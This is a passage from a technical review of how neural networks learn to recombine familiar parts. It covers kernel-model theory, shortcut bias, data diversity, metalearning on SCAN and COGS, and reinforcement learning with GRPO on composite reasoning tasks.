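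- Predicting the order in which upcoming tokens will appear, the method that the 2025 paper proposes, gave perfect accuracy on that larger graph.
- Predicting the model's own next internal state, which had also improved the Manhattan maps, solved close to 100% of problems on every graph tested in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*.
- Masked diffusion models, which start with hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps, came close to perfect accuracy in the April 2026 experiments. Some runs failed, depending on the initial parameters, and only filling in the path from the goal backwards gave a reliable signal.

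The paper on next-latent prediction reports that training models to predict several tokens ahead made them significantly worse at predicting the next one. The path-finding failure applies to models that have to give the path immediately. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that it doesn't conflict with proofs that next-token training can teach multi-step tasks when the training text includes the intermediate steps. If the text worked backwards from the goal before giving the answer, each step would be easy to learn.

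### Training on perturbed inputs

A 2026 proposal changes what the model sees before each prediction. In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues insert synonyms of some of the earlier words at random places and train the model to predict the original next token from the altered text. If x̃ is the altered version of the text before position t, training maximizes the average of

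$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid \tilde x_{<t}).$$

The model alters its input in the same way when people use it, so that an unfamiliar prompt may resemble something from training.

The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on a small set of Wikipedia articles and measured how closely its continuations resembled human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new method raised the score from 0.47 with ordinary training to 0.57 on web pages, and from 0.10 to 0.17 on stories from an online forum. An existing method scored 0.58 on the web pages. Altering the text only during training, or only during use, gave no significant gain, so the benefit came from changing the whole procedure, not from the new training objective alone.

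The paper also proves that perturbation can fully determine the predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose altering an unfamiliar prompt produces the same distribution of texts as altering some prompt from training. Then any two models of this kind that agree on the training prompts must also agree on the unfamiliar one. Inserting a few synonyms generally won't meet this condition, because most of the original prompt remains.

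Models can also agree on a wrong answer. In the circle problem, a procedure that always changed 6 points to 5 before they reached the model would meet the condition, but every model that fitted the five examples would then wrongly predict 16 regions for six points. Perturbation helps only if its changes should leave the correct answer the same.

The main experiments don't test reversed facts or path-finding. Synonyms probably wouldn't fix the reversal curse, because they leave Daphne Barrington's name before the description of her film, so the model still never has to predict the name from the description.

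## How the choice of training data separates the rules

Developers can change which rule a fixed training objective rewards by choosing different examples. The most direct way is to add examples on which the rules give different answers, as Ahuja and colleagues did with the 10,000 sentences that removed the linear rule from their network. Developers can also show each part in many combinations, so that fewer shortcuts fit, or make memorizing the training set harder than learning the rule.

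### How a simple model combines parts

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out how one class of learners handles new combinations. In a *kernel model*, as in the random-features model that Abbe and colleagues analysed, training adjusts only the output weights. The model's answer to a new input x depends only on how similar x is to each training example xᵢ:

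$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

Here K measures the similarity of two inputs, and training determines the numbers aᵢ. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that this similarity depends only on how many parts the inputs share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square, and less similar to a blue square.

For inputs with two parts, z₁ and z₂, the argument is short:

1. Let K₀ be the similarity of two inputs that share no part, and K₁ the similarity of two that share one.
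2. If the pair (z₁, z₂) never occurred in training, each training example shares z₁ with it, or z₂, or neither, but never both.
3. Every training example contributes aᵢK₀ to the answer. Those that contain z₁ contribute a further aᵢ(K₁ − K₀), and so do those that contain z₂.
4. The first of these extra amounts depends only on z₁ and the second only on z₂. The answer to the unseen pair is therefore a sum, f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

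For a pair that occurred in training, one training example shares both of its parts and adds a third term, f₁₂(z₁, z₂). This term lets the model fit any training answers, but the term is missing for unseen pairs.

Such a sum can solve addition but not *transitive equivalence*, the task of working out which items belong together. Suppose A, B and C form one class and D, E and F another, and the model must output +1 for two items of the same class and −1 otherwise. The training pairs are AB, BC, DE and EF, all labelled +1, and BE, labelled −1. A person could infer the labels of the four unseen pairs below. For comparison, the addition column treats A, D, C and F as the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4.

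| Unseen pair | Model's answer | Addition | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | f₁(A) + f₂(C) | 4 | +1 |
| D, F | f₁(D) + f₂(F) | 6 | +1 |
| A, F | f₁(A) + f₂(F) | 5 | −1 |
| D, C | f₁(D) + f₂(C) | 5 | −1 |

The first two rows contain the same four values as the last two, so the model's answers must have the same total in both halves. The correct answers for addition meet this condition, since 4 + 6 = 5 + 5. For equivalence, the total would have to be 2 in one half and −2 in the other, so no choice of values works. A model can, however, learn that A ranks above B and B above C by giving each item a value and subtracting one value from the other.

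### Memorization leak and shortcut bias

A kernel model can also fail on tasks that a sum can solve. Because gradient descent keeps the total of squared weights small, it usually splits each training answer between the parts and the pair. The share stored with the pair is missing when the parts appear in a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*. For addition they proved that the answer to an unseen pair with values v₁ and v₂ is

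$$m\,(v_1+v_2),\qquad m=\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}.$$

S measures how strongly the features represent each single part. It is at most ½, and at ½ the features don't represent pairs at all. The number p counts the values that appear with every other value in training. The formula assumes that these values average zero, and that the full set of values does too.

If the values run from −4 to 4 and S = 0.4, training on every pair that includes 0 gives p = 1 and m = 0.67, so the model's answer to 3 + 4 is about 4.7. Training on every pair that includes −1, 0 or 1 raises the answer to 6.0, and using −2 to 2 raises it to 6.4. Showing the parts in more combinations brings the model closer to the rule. The answer is the same whether the three training values are −1, 0 and 1 or −4, 0 and 4, although the first choice requires extrapolation to larger numbers.

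*Shortcut bias* is the tendency to rely on a part of the input that happens to predict most of the training answers. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's example, each of two features points to category 1 or 2. In context 1 the answer follows the first feature, and in context 2 it follows the second. A kernel model can represent this rule by assigning a value to each pair of context and feature. But the hardest version of the task leaves one kind of input out of training.

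| First feature | Second feature | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 (never shown) | 2 | 1 |

The shortcut of answering with the number of the context is right in four of the six training cases and wrong in both missing ones. Some models used it, memorized the exceptions and scored 0% on the missing cases, while others scored 100%. The result depended on how strongly a model's features represented pairs of parts, which is affected by choices such as the number of layers. Each category had three feature values, so the missing row covers nine combinations. When the researchers left out only four of the nine, the shortcut was right on 9/16 of the training examples instead of 2/3, and a much wider range of models learned the intended rule.

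They then trained deep networks on images of digits or objects placed side by side. On addition, the networks' answers for unseen pairs were roughly proportional to the true sums but too small. The answers were closer to the true sums when the training set was larger. Moving the digits apart also helped, and it made one type of network represent the digits less as a unit. On the context task, the networks did worse than chance on the hardest version and better than chance on the easier ones.

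These experiments matched the theory in the direction of the errors but not in their exact size, and one comparison of interpolation with extrapolation contradicted it. They also covered only tasks that a sum can solve. Deep networks can change their internal features during training, so the proof about transitive equivalence doesn't apply to them.

### More examples or more combinations

If the number of combinations matters, adding examples of the same combinations should help less than adding new ones. *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) tests this with questions about computer-drawn blocks. Each block has one of two sizes, two materials, three shapes and eight colours. The paper's dataset, CLEVR-HOPE, has 29 versions, each leaving out one pair of attributes, such as "rubber cylinder", from both pictures and questions.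 The paper measures the *systematicity gap*, the difference in accuracy between questions about the missing pair and questions about familiar pairs.

The main model was LXMERT, a transformer that handles pictures and text. As the training set grew from 25,000 to 560,000 examples, accuracy generally rose, but the average gap levelled off at 5 to 6 percentage points. The gap varied with the number of combinations a pair allows. It settled at 7 to 14 points for pairs with six combinations, such as material and shape (2 materials × 3 shapes), but was typically close to zero for pairs with 16 or 24, even though the model saw fewer examples of each combination.

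A likely reason is that missing pairs create shortcuts. Without rubber cylinders, every cylinder in training is metal, so the model can tell a cylinder's material from its shape. This shortcut works for one object in five if the remaining five combinations of shape and material are equally common. Without cyan rubber objects, the model can tell material from color only for cyan objects, which are one in fifteen.

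Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that all the pairs with 16 or 24 combinations involve colour, so colour may simply be easier to recombine. They argue that difficulty alone doesn't explain the order of the gaps. LXMERT was less accurate when the missing pair combined material and shape than when it combined material and size, but the gap was larger for material and size, which allow only four combinations.

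Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, avoided this problem by keeping the attributes the same and varying how many combinations of them they showed in training. They trained image networks from scratch to name two attributes of each picture, such as the colour and identity of a digit.

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on the other combinations |
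|---|---|
| Up to 10% | About chance |
| 25–75% | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Above 90% on most datasets |

These figures are favorable to the networks, because the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best version of each one.

They also quadrupled the number of pictures without adding combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. But each attribute value in that experiment appeared with only one partner. If every red digit is a 3 and every 3 is red, a network can name the colour by recognizing the digit, and more red 3s won't change that. CLEVR-HOPE is better evidence about the effect of adding pictures in less extreme cases.

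Uselis and colleagues traced the improvement to the networks' internal features. With enough variety, the features for a red circle came close to the sum of one list of numbers for "red" and another for "circle". A network with this structure can work out a blue square from familiar pictures:

$$\text{blue square}=\text{red square}+\text{blue circle}-\text{red circle}.$$

If the structure is exact and the lists for different values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are provably enough to learn a classifier that handles all the others. But networks trained from scratch developed the structure only when trained on most of the combinations. CLIP and DINOv2, two large pretrained models, had it in part. In every dataset, the best model identified at least one attribute with over 90% accuracy, but no model was perfect. Web data may explain part of the shortfall, since plausible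 combinations such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" occur rarely or never in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images.

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025), from the same month, reported that ordinary networks succeed once they are large enough and have enough data. Its title seems to contradict the point above, but the researchers increased the number of different combinations, not the number of examples of each. Like those of Kobayashi and colleagues, their tasks combined a few modules from a larger set. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks predicted the answers on held-out combinations almost perfectly (R² between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect). This held whether the researchers described the task in words, by examples or in a scrambled code. The number of training tasks needed also grew more slowly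 than the number of possible tasks.

The choice of combinations mattered as well. A network can't learn a module that never appears, and it also fails if the modules in one group appear only with each other. For example, suppose training adds A or B only to C or D, and E or F only to G or H. If we raise the values of A and B by 5 and lower those of C and D by 5, every training sum stays the same but A + G changes, so the training data can't determine A + G. In the experiments, a few very common modules did no harm, but a few rare ones noticeably lowered performance.

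Variety may also explain why networks on the COGS test could use words in new ways but not phrases. Moisio and colleagues point out that the COGS training set has many nouns but few ways of building a noun phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" have the same construction, while "a cat on a mat" has a different one. They created variants of COGS and over a hundred variants of SCAN with different numbers of constructions, and found that success rose with the number of constructions equally for words and phrases. If variety is the explanation, the earlier failures were due more to the training sets than to transformers. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proposes a continuous measure of how well training covers the parts of a task, which would make such comparisons easier.

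### When memorizing costs more than the rule

Variety also affects how much capacity each solution needs. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16 and 4,960 ways to choose three from 32, so a network that stores every combination separately needs almost nine times the capacity when the number of modules doubles. Redhardt and colleagues proved that an ordinary network can compute all the tasks to any chosen accuracy with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. A preference for simple solutions therefore favors the rule more strongly as modules are added. The proof shows that the smaller network exists, but not that gradient descent will find it.

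Memorizing takes time as well as capacity. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) measured how long generative models took to learn a rule and how long they took to start memorizing. More complex rules took longer to learn. The time before memorization didn't depend on the rule, but it grew with the number of examples. With 1,024 or 2,048 examples, the models started memorizing before they had learned one of the harder rules. With about 4,000 or more, they learned that rule first. More examples helped here because the alternative to learning the rule was memorization, not a shortcut.

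It isn't clear that variety can permanently prevent memorization. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that above some critical number of training tasks, a transformer settles on a general method and never memorizes. In a similar setting, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that transformers kept moving closer to the memorizing solution even when variety exceeded a threshold that earlier researchers had proposed. They were also moving closer to the general solution, but at some levels of variety they approached the memorizing one faster, so longer training might still end in memorization. A more drastic measure is to give words new meanings in every training problem, which makes memorized meanings useless.

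### Giving the rule its own module

Some training sets require a model to memorize part of the answer, and this can interfere with learning a rule for the rest. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) studied this in a family of small datasets. In one, three features with two possible values each (size, shape and colour) describe eight objects, and each object also has a unique tag. The network must produce some outputs that depend only on the features and others that are unique to the object.

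A network that learned the feature-based outputs separately would need only three suitable examples, and four random ones are enough 91% of the time. Learning the unique outputs requires all eight examples. Jarvis and colleagues proved that, for any dataset in the family, a fully connected linear network trained by gradient descent never learns the two kinds of output separately. The same internal component produces both kinds, so the tag always has some influence on the feature-based outputs.

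They then divided the network into modules. The feature-based outputs became fully independent of the tags only when one module received just the features and produced just those outputs. Separating the outputs alone helped, but any tag information in the module's input kept them from becoming fully independent.

They also trained nonlinear networks to read three handwritten digits. The networks had to name each digit and choose one of 1,000 labels for the whole number. In a network with shared layers, the whole-number task interfered with naming the digits. A network with separate layers for the two tasks named the digits in new images with almost no error. No other answers from either network generalized well.

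Jarvis and colleagues conclude that modular architecture is necessary for systematicity, but their conclusion depends on a strict definition that counts any influence from the tag as failure. Redhardt and colleagues' ordinary networks generalized well without modules, on data that didn't require a separate label for each combination. In the digit experiment, leaving out the whole-number labels would presumably have removed much of the interference too. That isn't possible when users need both answers. How to find the right division into modules automatically remains an open question.

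### Finding the missing examples

Developers often don't know which shortcut a model will learn, so they don't know which examples to add. They can instead train on data from several environments, such as different hospitals or regions, and favor rules that work equally well in all of them. If cows stand on grass in 95% of one region's photographs and 60% of another's, a classifier that uses the background will have very different error rates in the two regions. Risk extrapolation penalizes such differences in loss, and Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group of examples. Neither method can reveal a correlation that holds in every environment, because the shortcut then works equally well everywhere. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested Group DRO on images that joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a 1 to a truck. When every training image followed this pairing,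 Group DRO did no better than guessing on images that mixed the pairs. Lee and colleagues add that developers typically need group labels to tune such methods.

Their own method is to look for the ambiguity and then ask a person to resolve it. Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. The developer also has unlabelled photographs from the place where people will use the model, including some cows on sand.

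1. Train one network with several output heads, each of which must classify the labelled photographs correctly.
2. Penalize the heads for giving related answers on the unlabelled photographs. One head may then go by the animal and another by the background.
3. Find the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label a few.
4. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

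For heads h₁, h₂ and so on, training minimizes

$$\sum_i L(h_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(h_i,h_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i R(h_i),$$

where L is the usual loss on labelled examples, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the other terms. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs, which is zero when one head's answers tell us nothing about the other's. R discourages a head from giving nearly everything the same label. The method doesn't simply reward disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another on those photographs would rely on the same feature.

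Lee and colleagues tried this on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background always matched the bird during training. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 34.8% for two separately trained networks and 82.4% for the new method. With four labels to choose between the heads, the new method also beat two methods that used 128 labels for further training.

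Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved that varied heads alone don't guarantee success. With two classes and N new inputs, there can be 2N − 1 rules that all fit the training data, agree with one another on at most half the new inputs, and are right on at most half of them. A case with four inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose the right answer to all four is 1, and consider seven rules that fit the training data but answer the new inputs like this:

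| Rule | Answers to the four new inputs | Number right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Any two of these rules agree on either two inputs or none, so they vary as much as the method requires. But even if someone labelled all four inputs and picked the best rule, that rule would be right only half the time.

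So the method worked on the birds because the network's inductive bias made one of the heads use the right feature. Benoit and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on the network. Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and adding more heads didn't recover the lost accuracy.

Accuracy also depended on how often the shortcut was right on the unlabelled examples. Lee and colleagues' method worked best when the shortcut was right on half of them, since two unrelated heads agree about half the time. D-BAT, a similar method that pushes its models to disagree on every unlabelled example, worked best when the shortcut was always wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other proportions. A developer who doesn't yet know the shortcut can't easily check the proportion in advance.

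## Training on tasks that require recombination

Developers can choose a training task that a model can't do well without recombining familiar parts, instead of searching for missing examples. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) argue that ordinary training gives a network neither an incentive to recombine parts nor practice at it. When a network trains on a fixed list of commands, its loss depends only on how it answers those commands, so being able to answer other combinations wouldn't lower the loss, and the network never has to try them.

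Irie and Lake give the same explanation for catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task loses its ability to do the first. While the network trains on the second task, the loss covers only that task, so forgetting the first does not increase the loss. Researchers had tried adding a penalty to protect the old parameters, but this was only partly effective. Irie and Lake recommend putting the desired behaviour into the objective, which here means training on many sequences of tasks and scoring the network on all the tasks at the end of each sequence.

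### One training episode

The method they recommend is metalearning, and they call each small learning problem an episode. An episode has three components: demonstrations S, a query X and a target answer Y. Training adjusts the parameters θ to maximize

$$p_\theta\big(Y^{\text{target}}\mid S^{\text{demo}},\,X^{\text{query}}\big),$$

the probability of the target given the demonstrations and the query. The network reads the demonstrations as part of its input, much as a language model reads worked examples in a prompt.

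Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used this method to train for systematic generalization. One episode might go like this:

1. The demonstrations are "skip" → A, "jump" → B and "jump twice" → B B.
2. The query is "skip twice", which isn't among the demonstrations.
3. The target is A A, and training raises the probability that the network gives to this answer.
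4. In the next episode the meanings change. If "jump" now means C, "jump twice" means C C.

If "skip" meant A in every episode, the network could store "skip twice means A A" in its parameters and ignore the demonstrations. This shortcut would have the same loss as the intended rule. If the meaning of "skip" is drawn at random from six symbols in each episode, the stored answer is right in only one episode in six. This raises ε, the share of training cases on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree, from zero to 5/6. Copying the output of the nearest demonstration, "jump twice", also fails because it uses the symbol for "jump".

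### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni compared such a network with people on a small invented language. In this language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one, while three other words are functions.

| Instruction | Correct output | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| dax fep | red red red | Repeats three times |
| wif blicket dax | green red green | Alternates |
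| dax kiki lug | blue red | Reverses the order of its two sides |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green | Reverses the result of another function |

Twenty-five people studied 14 instructions paired with their outputs, then answered 10 new instructions with the examples still on screen. The network, a small transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, had trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated word meanings and functions. The researchers excluded the language of the human test from training, including versions with the words and colours renamed. The network's parameters didn't change during the test.

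| | New instructions answered correctly | Those with longer outputs than any example |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.7% | 72.5% |
| Network, answers sampled by probability | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| Network, most probable answer | 100% | 100% |
| Same type of network, trained only on the 14 examples | 0% | 0% |

The two middle rows come from the most systematic of ten training runs. Lake and Baroni aimed for the close match between 82.4% and 80.7%, so it is less surprising than it looks. They wanted a model of human behaviour, mistakes included, so they replaced the correct target with a humanlike guess for 20% of the training queries. Half of these guesses translated every word into one circle, and the other half could swap the two sides of a function. The 100% score is better evidence than this match that the network had learned to combine words by rule.

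A control experiment suggests that practice with new combinations was essential. Lake and Baroni trained another copy of the network on the same demonstrations, but every query repeated one of them. They then scored how well each network predicted people's answers by the total log-probability it gave them. The full method scored −358, the copying version −1,586 and uniform guessing −1,927. These scores measure fit to people's answers, not accuracy, but people were mostly right, so a network that could combine the words should have scored much higher than the copying version did.

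*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar result for metalearning in another kind of experiment. After metalearning, a network performed well on combinations of colour and animal missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when the examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

### Results on SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni made episodes for the SCAN commands and the COGS sentences by shuffling words in the existing training sets. In 95% of SCAN episodes, they randomly swapped the words "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right" with one another, and did the same with the six actions. Words such as "twice" and "and" kept their meanings. In the test, all words had their original meanings, and the network received ten examples from the training set before answering.

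| Test | Ordinary training | Metalearning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" inside longer commands | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0% | 99.9% |
| COGS, familiar words in new uses | 93.9% | 99.1% |

Shuffling indicates to the network that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk", which the original "jump" test did not. When the two words change places, "walk twice" becomes "jump twice", so the network sees "jump" in all the positions where the original training set used only other verbs. The form of the test command is then familiar, and the network only has to infer what "jump" means this time. But the researchers had to decide which words could be exchanged. They did the same for COGS, with separate groups for common nouns, names and two kinds of verb, though they suggest that a learner could discover such groups from how words are distributed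 in text.

Exchanging words gives no practice with new sentence structures. The method scored 0% on the three COGS tests with new structures and on SCAN's test with longer action sequences. But in the invented language, where every episode had new functions as well as new word meanings, the network produced longer outputs than it had seen in the demonstrations. The kinds of generalization it could manage apparently depended on what it had practised in the episodes.

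### Are the episodes new enough?

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, deny that these results show systematic generalization. They compared each episode's set of three functions across the 100,000 training episodes and Lake and Baroni's 200 validation episodes. When they ignored the names of the words and colours, 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a set that also occurred in training. The network could therefore have memorized these sets and used the demonstrations only to find out which word names which function.

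This is a serious objection to using the validation episodes as evidence, but it applies less to the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni excluded that test's language from training, including renamed versions of it. Woydt and colleagues don't compare accuracy on the 179 familiar sets with accuracy on the 21 new ones, which would be a direct check.

Woydt and colleagues also ran the trained network ten times on each query in the validation episodes. In the three worst episodes, it was right 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In the first of these, one word doubles whatever comes before it and another triples it. The only demonstration of the doubling word also contains the tripling word, and its output is six circles. A careful reader could infer that the new word means "twice", because it turned three circles into six. The network often treated it as another word for "thrice". They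 point out that the network never tests a candidate meaning against the demonstrations before answering.

These are the three worst episodes out of 200, and the paper gives no average for the rest. The closest overall figures are Lake and Baroni's for the language that people learned, which are 82.4% for sampled answers and 100% for the most probable ones. The network that Woydt and colleagues tested seems, from its label, to be the one trained with humanlike errors. If so, its training targets included some wrong answers, and even a network that imitated them perfectly would score only somewhat above 80% when sampled. An accuracy of 41% is still far below that, so the confusion between "twice" and "thrice" is a real failure.

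Lake and Baroni had already said that metalearning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its queries differ from its own demonstrations, but that it won't by itself enable a standard network to handle unfamiliar kinds of episodes. Irie and Lake add that someone usually has to design the episodes by hand. They think ordinary text may supply some natural ones, because when an article introduces a new term and then uses it in a new phrase, training on the article rewards a language model for learning the term quickly and combining it with other words.

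The two sides agree about much of the behaviour but not about what it proves. Woydt and colleagues hold that a systematic learner must consistently avoid erratic mistakes, which requires symbolic representations inside the network and the ability to test and correct its own rules. Griffiths and colleagues instead judge networks against human behaviour. People also use heuristics that depart from strict rules, and networks trained by metalearning have captured the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models have. By that standard, occasional errors don't disqualify a network as a model of human thought, though they matter more to someone who needs the rule followed every time.

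### Rewarding the final answer

Reinforcement learning can give a model an incentive to combine skills and practice at doing so, without the worked solutions that supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce. The model writes its own solution r to a question q, and a program checks the final answer, setting v(q, r) to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training maximizes the average of v over the model's attempts. A model that has two skills but can't combine them gets no reward on a question that requires both.

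Several recent studies use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer gets a score that compares its reward vᵢ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{v_i-\operatorname{mean}(v_1,\dots,v_G)}{\operatorname{std}(v_1,\dots,v_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

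This is one reason a model may need the separate skills first. Suppose a question takes three steps, and the model gets each step right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It then answers the whole question correctly 22% of the time, and 86% of groups of eight answers contain at least one correct answer. If it gets each step right only 10% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups do.

### Separate skills first, then composite questions

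*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this order of training with biographies of invented people, whose details couldn't have appeared in pretraining. The two skills are recalling facts learned in training and using new facts given in the prompt, and a composite question requires both. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's new chief editor and ask for the occupation of her business partner, whom the model has to remember from training.

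Each question follows a chain of two to five relations, such as "chief editor", "business partner" and "occupation". The team tested Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on familiar chains with new people, new chains of familiar relations, and chains with a relation that was absent from the training questions.

| Training | Familiar chains | New chains, familiar relations | An unseen relation |
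|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| The same, then rewards on separate skills | 28.4% | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| Supervised on separate skills, then rewards on 12,800 composite questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| Supervised, separate and composite questions mixed | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |
| Supervised, about 181,000 composite questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

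The first two rows show that the model didn't combine the skills on its own, and that rewarding each skill separately made little difference. Rewarding it on composite questions roughly doubled accuracy at every level. When the model had learned only one of the two skills beforehand, the same rewards helped much less.

Cheng and colleagues' results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that supervised training memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes. The middle column of their table tests systematic generalization, and the model that scored best there had purely supervised training on composite questions. A model that had only memorized chains wouldn't get 76% of new ones right. That model did see about fourteen times as many composite questions, but reinforcement learning also did no better in that column than the mixed supervised training.

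The advantage is in the last column. It remained when both models received rewards on composite questions, one after supervised training on separate skills and the other after supervised training on composites. Averaged over three runs, the model trained first on separate skills correctly answered 48.8% of the questions with an unseen relation, and the model trained first on composites answered 31.5%. On new chains of familiar relations they were about equal, at 66.3% and 67.5%. With a small Llama model, training on composites first gave better results on those chains (71.5% versus 58.8%) but worse results on unseen relations (17.1% versus 36.9%).

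The supervised results also depended on the order of the data. When the model learned the separate skills first and then had supervised training on composite questions alone, its accuracy on unseen relations was less than half of what it reached when trained with rewards. Supervised training on a mixture of all the questions raised accuracy to 43.3%. Perhaps the mixture kept the model practicing the separate skills while it learned to combine them.

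Starting accuracy doesn't fully explain which models benefit from training with rewards. Some models trained on a small share of the composite questions started out as accurate as the model trained on the two separate skills, but they gained almost nothing. They presumably produced enough right answers to learn from, so they must have lacked something else. Cheng and colleagues found that training on separate skills kept the internal activations for recall separate from those for reading the prompt, while training on composites left the two mixed together. They suggest that this separation makes the skills easier to reuse.

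### Whether practice on the parts is enough

Teaching each part alone is often easier, since short tasks are simpler to write and check. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding single operations with rewarding sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. In one task, the model edits a list. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to give [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, to give [2, 5, 4, 3].

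Training on single operations usually improved performance on single operations but transferred poorly to sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on both. The difference between the two kinds of training was small when a sequence repeated one operation and larger when it alternated between insertions and deletions. Models from three families showed the same pattern on the alternating sequences.

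He and colleagues explain this in two ways. The first is that errors accumulate, so a model that gets each operation right 98% of the time gets thirty in a row right only about 55% of the time. The second is that the model also has to work on lists that its own earlier steps produced, and training on single operations may not cover these.

Each sequence contains several operations, so the second group got more practice at each operation in the same number of training steps. But this can't explain the result on the hardest task, building a tree in which each entry combines results from two branches. On that task, every model was nearly perfect on single steps, but the model trained on single steps still scored almost zero on the larger trees.

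The team also tried supervised training on sequences, using worked solutions written by a program. The resulting model did well on problems of the size used in training but much worse on larger ones, where reinforcement learning did better. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* offers a theoretical explanation for such differences. It treats a solution as built from reusable modules, and argues that supervised training tends to keep a model close to the solutions it has seen, while reinforcement learning helps it recombine the modules.

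Earlier results on training the parts alone were mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models rewarded on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each but improved little on problems that needed both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After being rewarded on six single skills, such as rotating an object or adding gravity, it could write programs that combined them, which it had almost never managed before. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that two pieces of simulation code can be merged directly, while a mathematical problem may need a new step to connect the two skills. The coding model's score stayed near zero on kinds of motion that required a different method.

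### Linking problems that already exist

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, made composite problems by linking existing mathematics problems. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. The composite problem defines X as this sum and Y as X − 6, which equals 1, and replaces a 1 in a second problem with Y. The model has to solve the first problem to get the second one right, and the reward depends only on the final answer.

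The main reason for linking problems was to avoid wasting easy ones. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the original set, was soon solving about 75% of the problems on all eight tries, so it no longer learned anything from them. Linking those problems made them hard enough to be useful again. The table gives the model's average score on six standard tests after training on sets of about the same size.

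| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original problems | 28.1% |
| Two problems in one prompt, not linked | 24.8% |
| Linked, with the first answer supplied | 28.0% |
| Linked | 30.3% |

The benefit therefore didn't come from longer prompts, and it disappeared when the model was given the first answer instead of having to find it and use it in the next step. But supplying that answer also makes the problem easier, so the comparison can't show whether the benefit came from practice at combining steps or from practice on harder problems.

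A test with chains of three problems gives more direct evidence about combining. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 40.3% of these chains after training on single problems and 69.4% after training on linked pairs. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58.5% and 78.4%. The models rarely bypassed the first problem. Only 0.43% of the attempts that Xu and colleagues analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate value.

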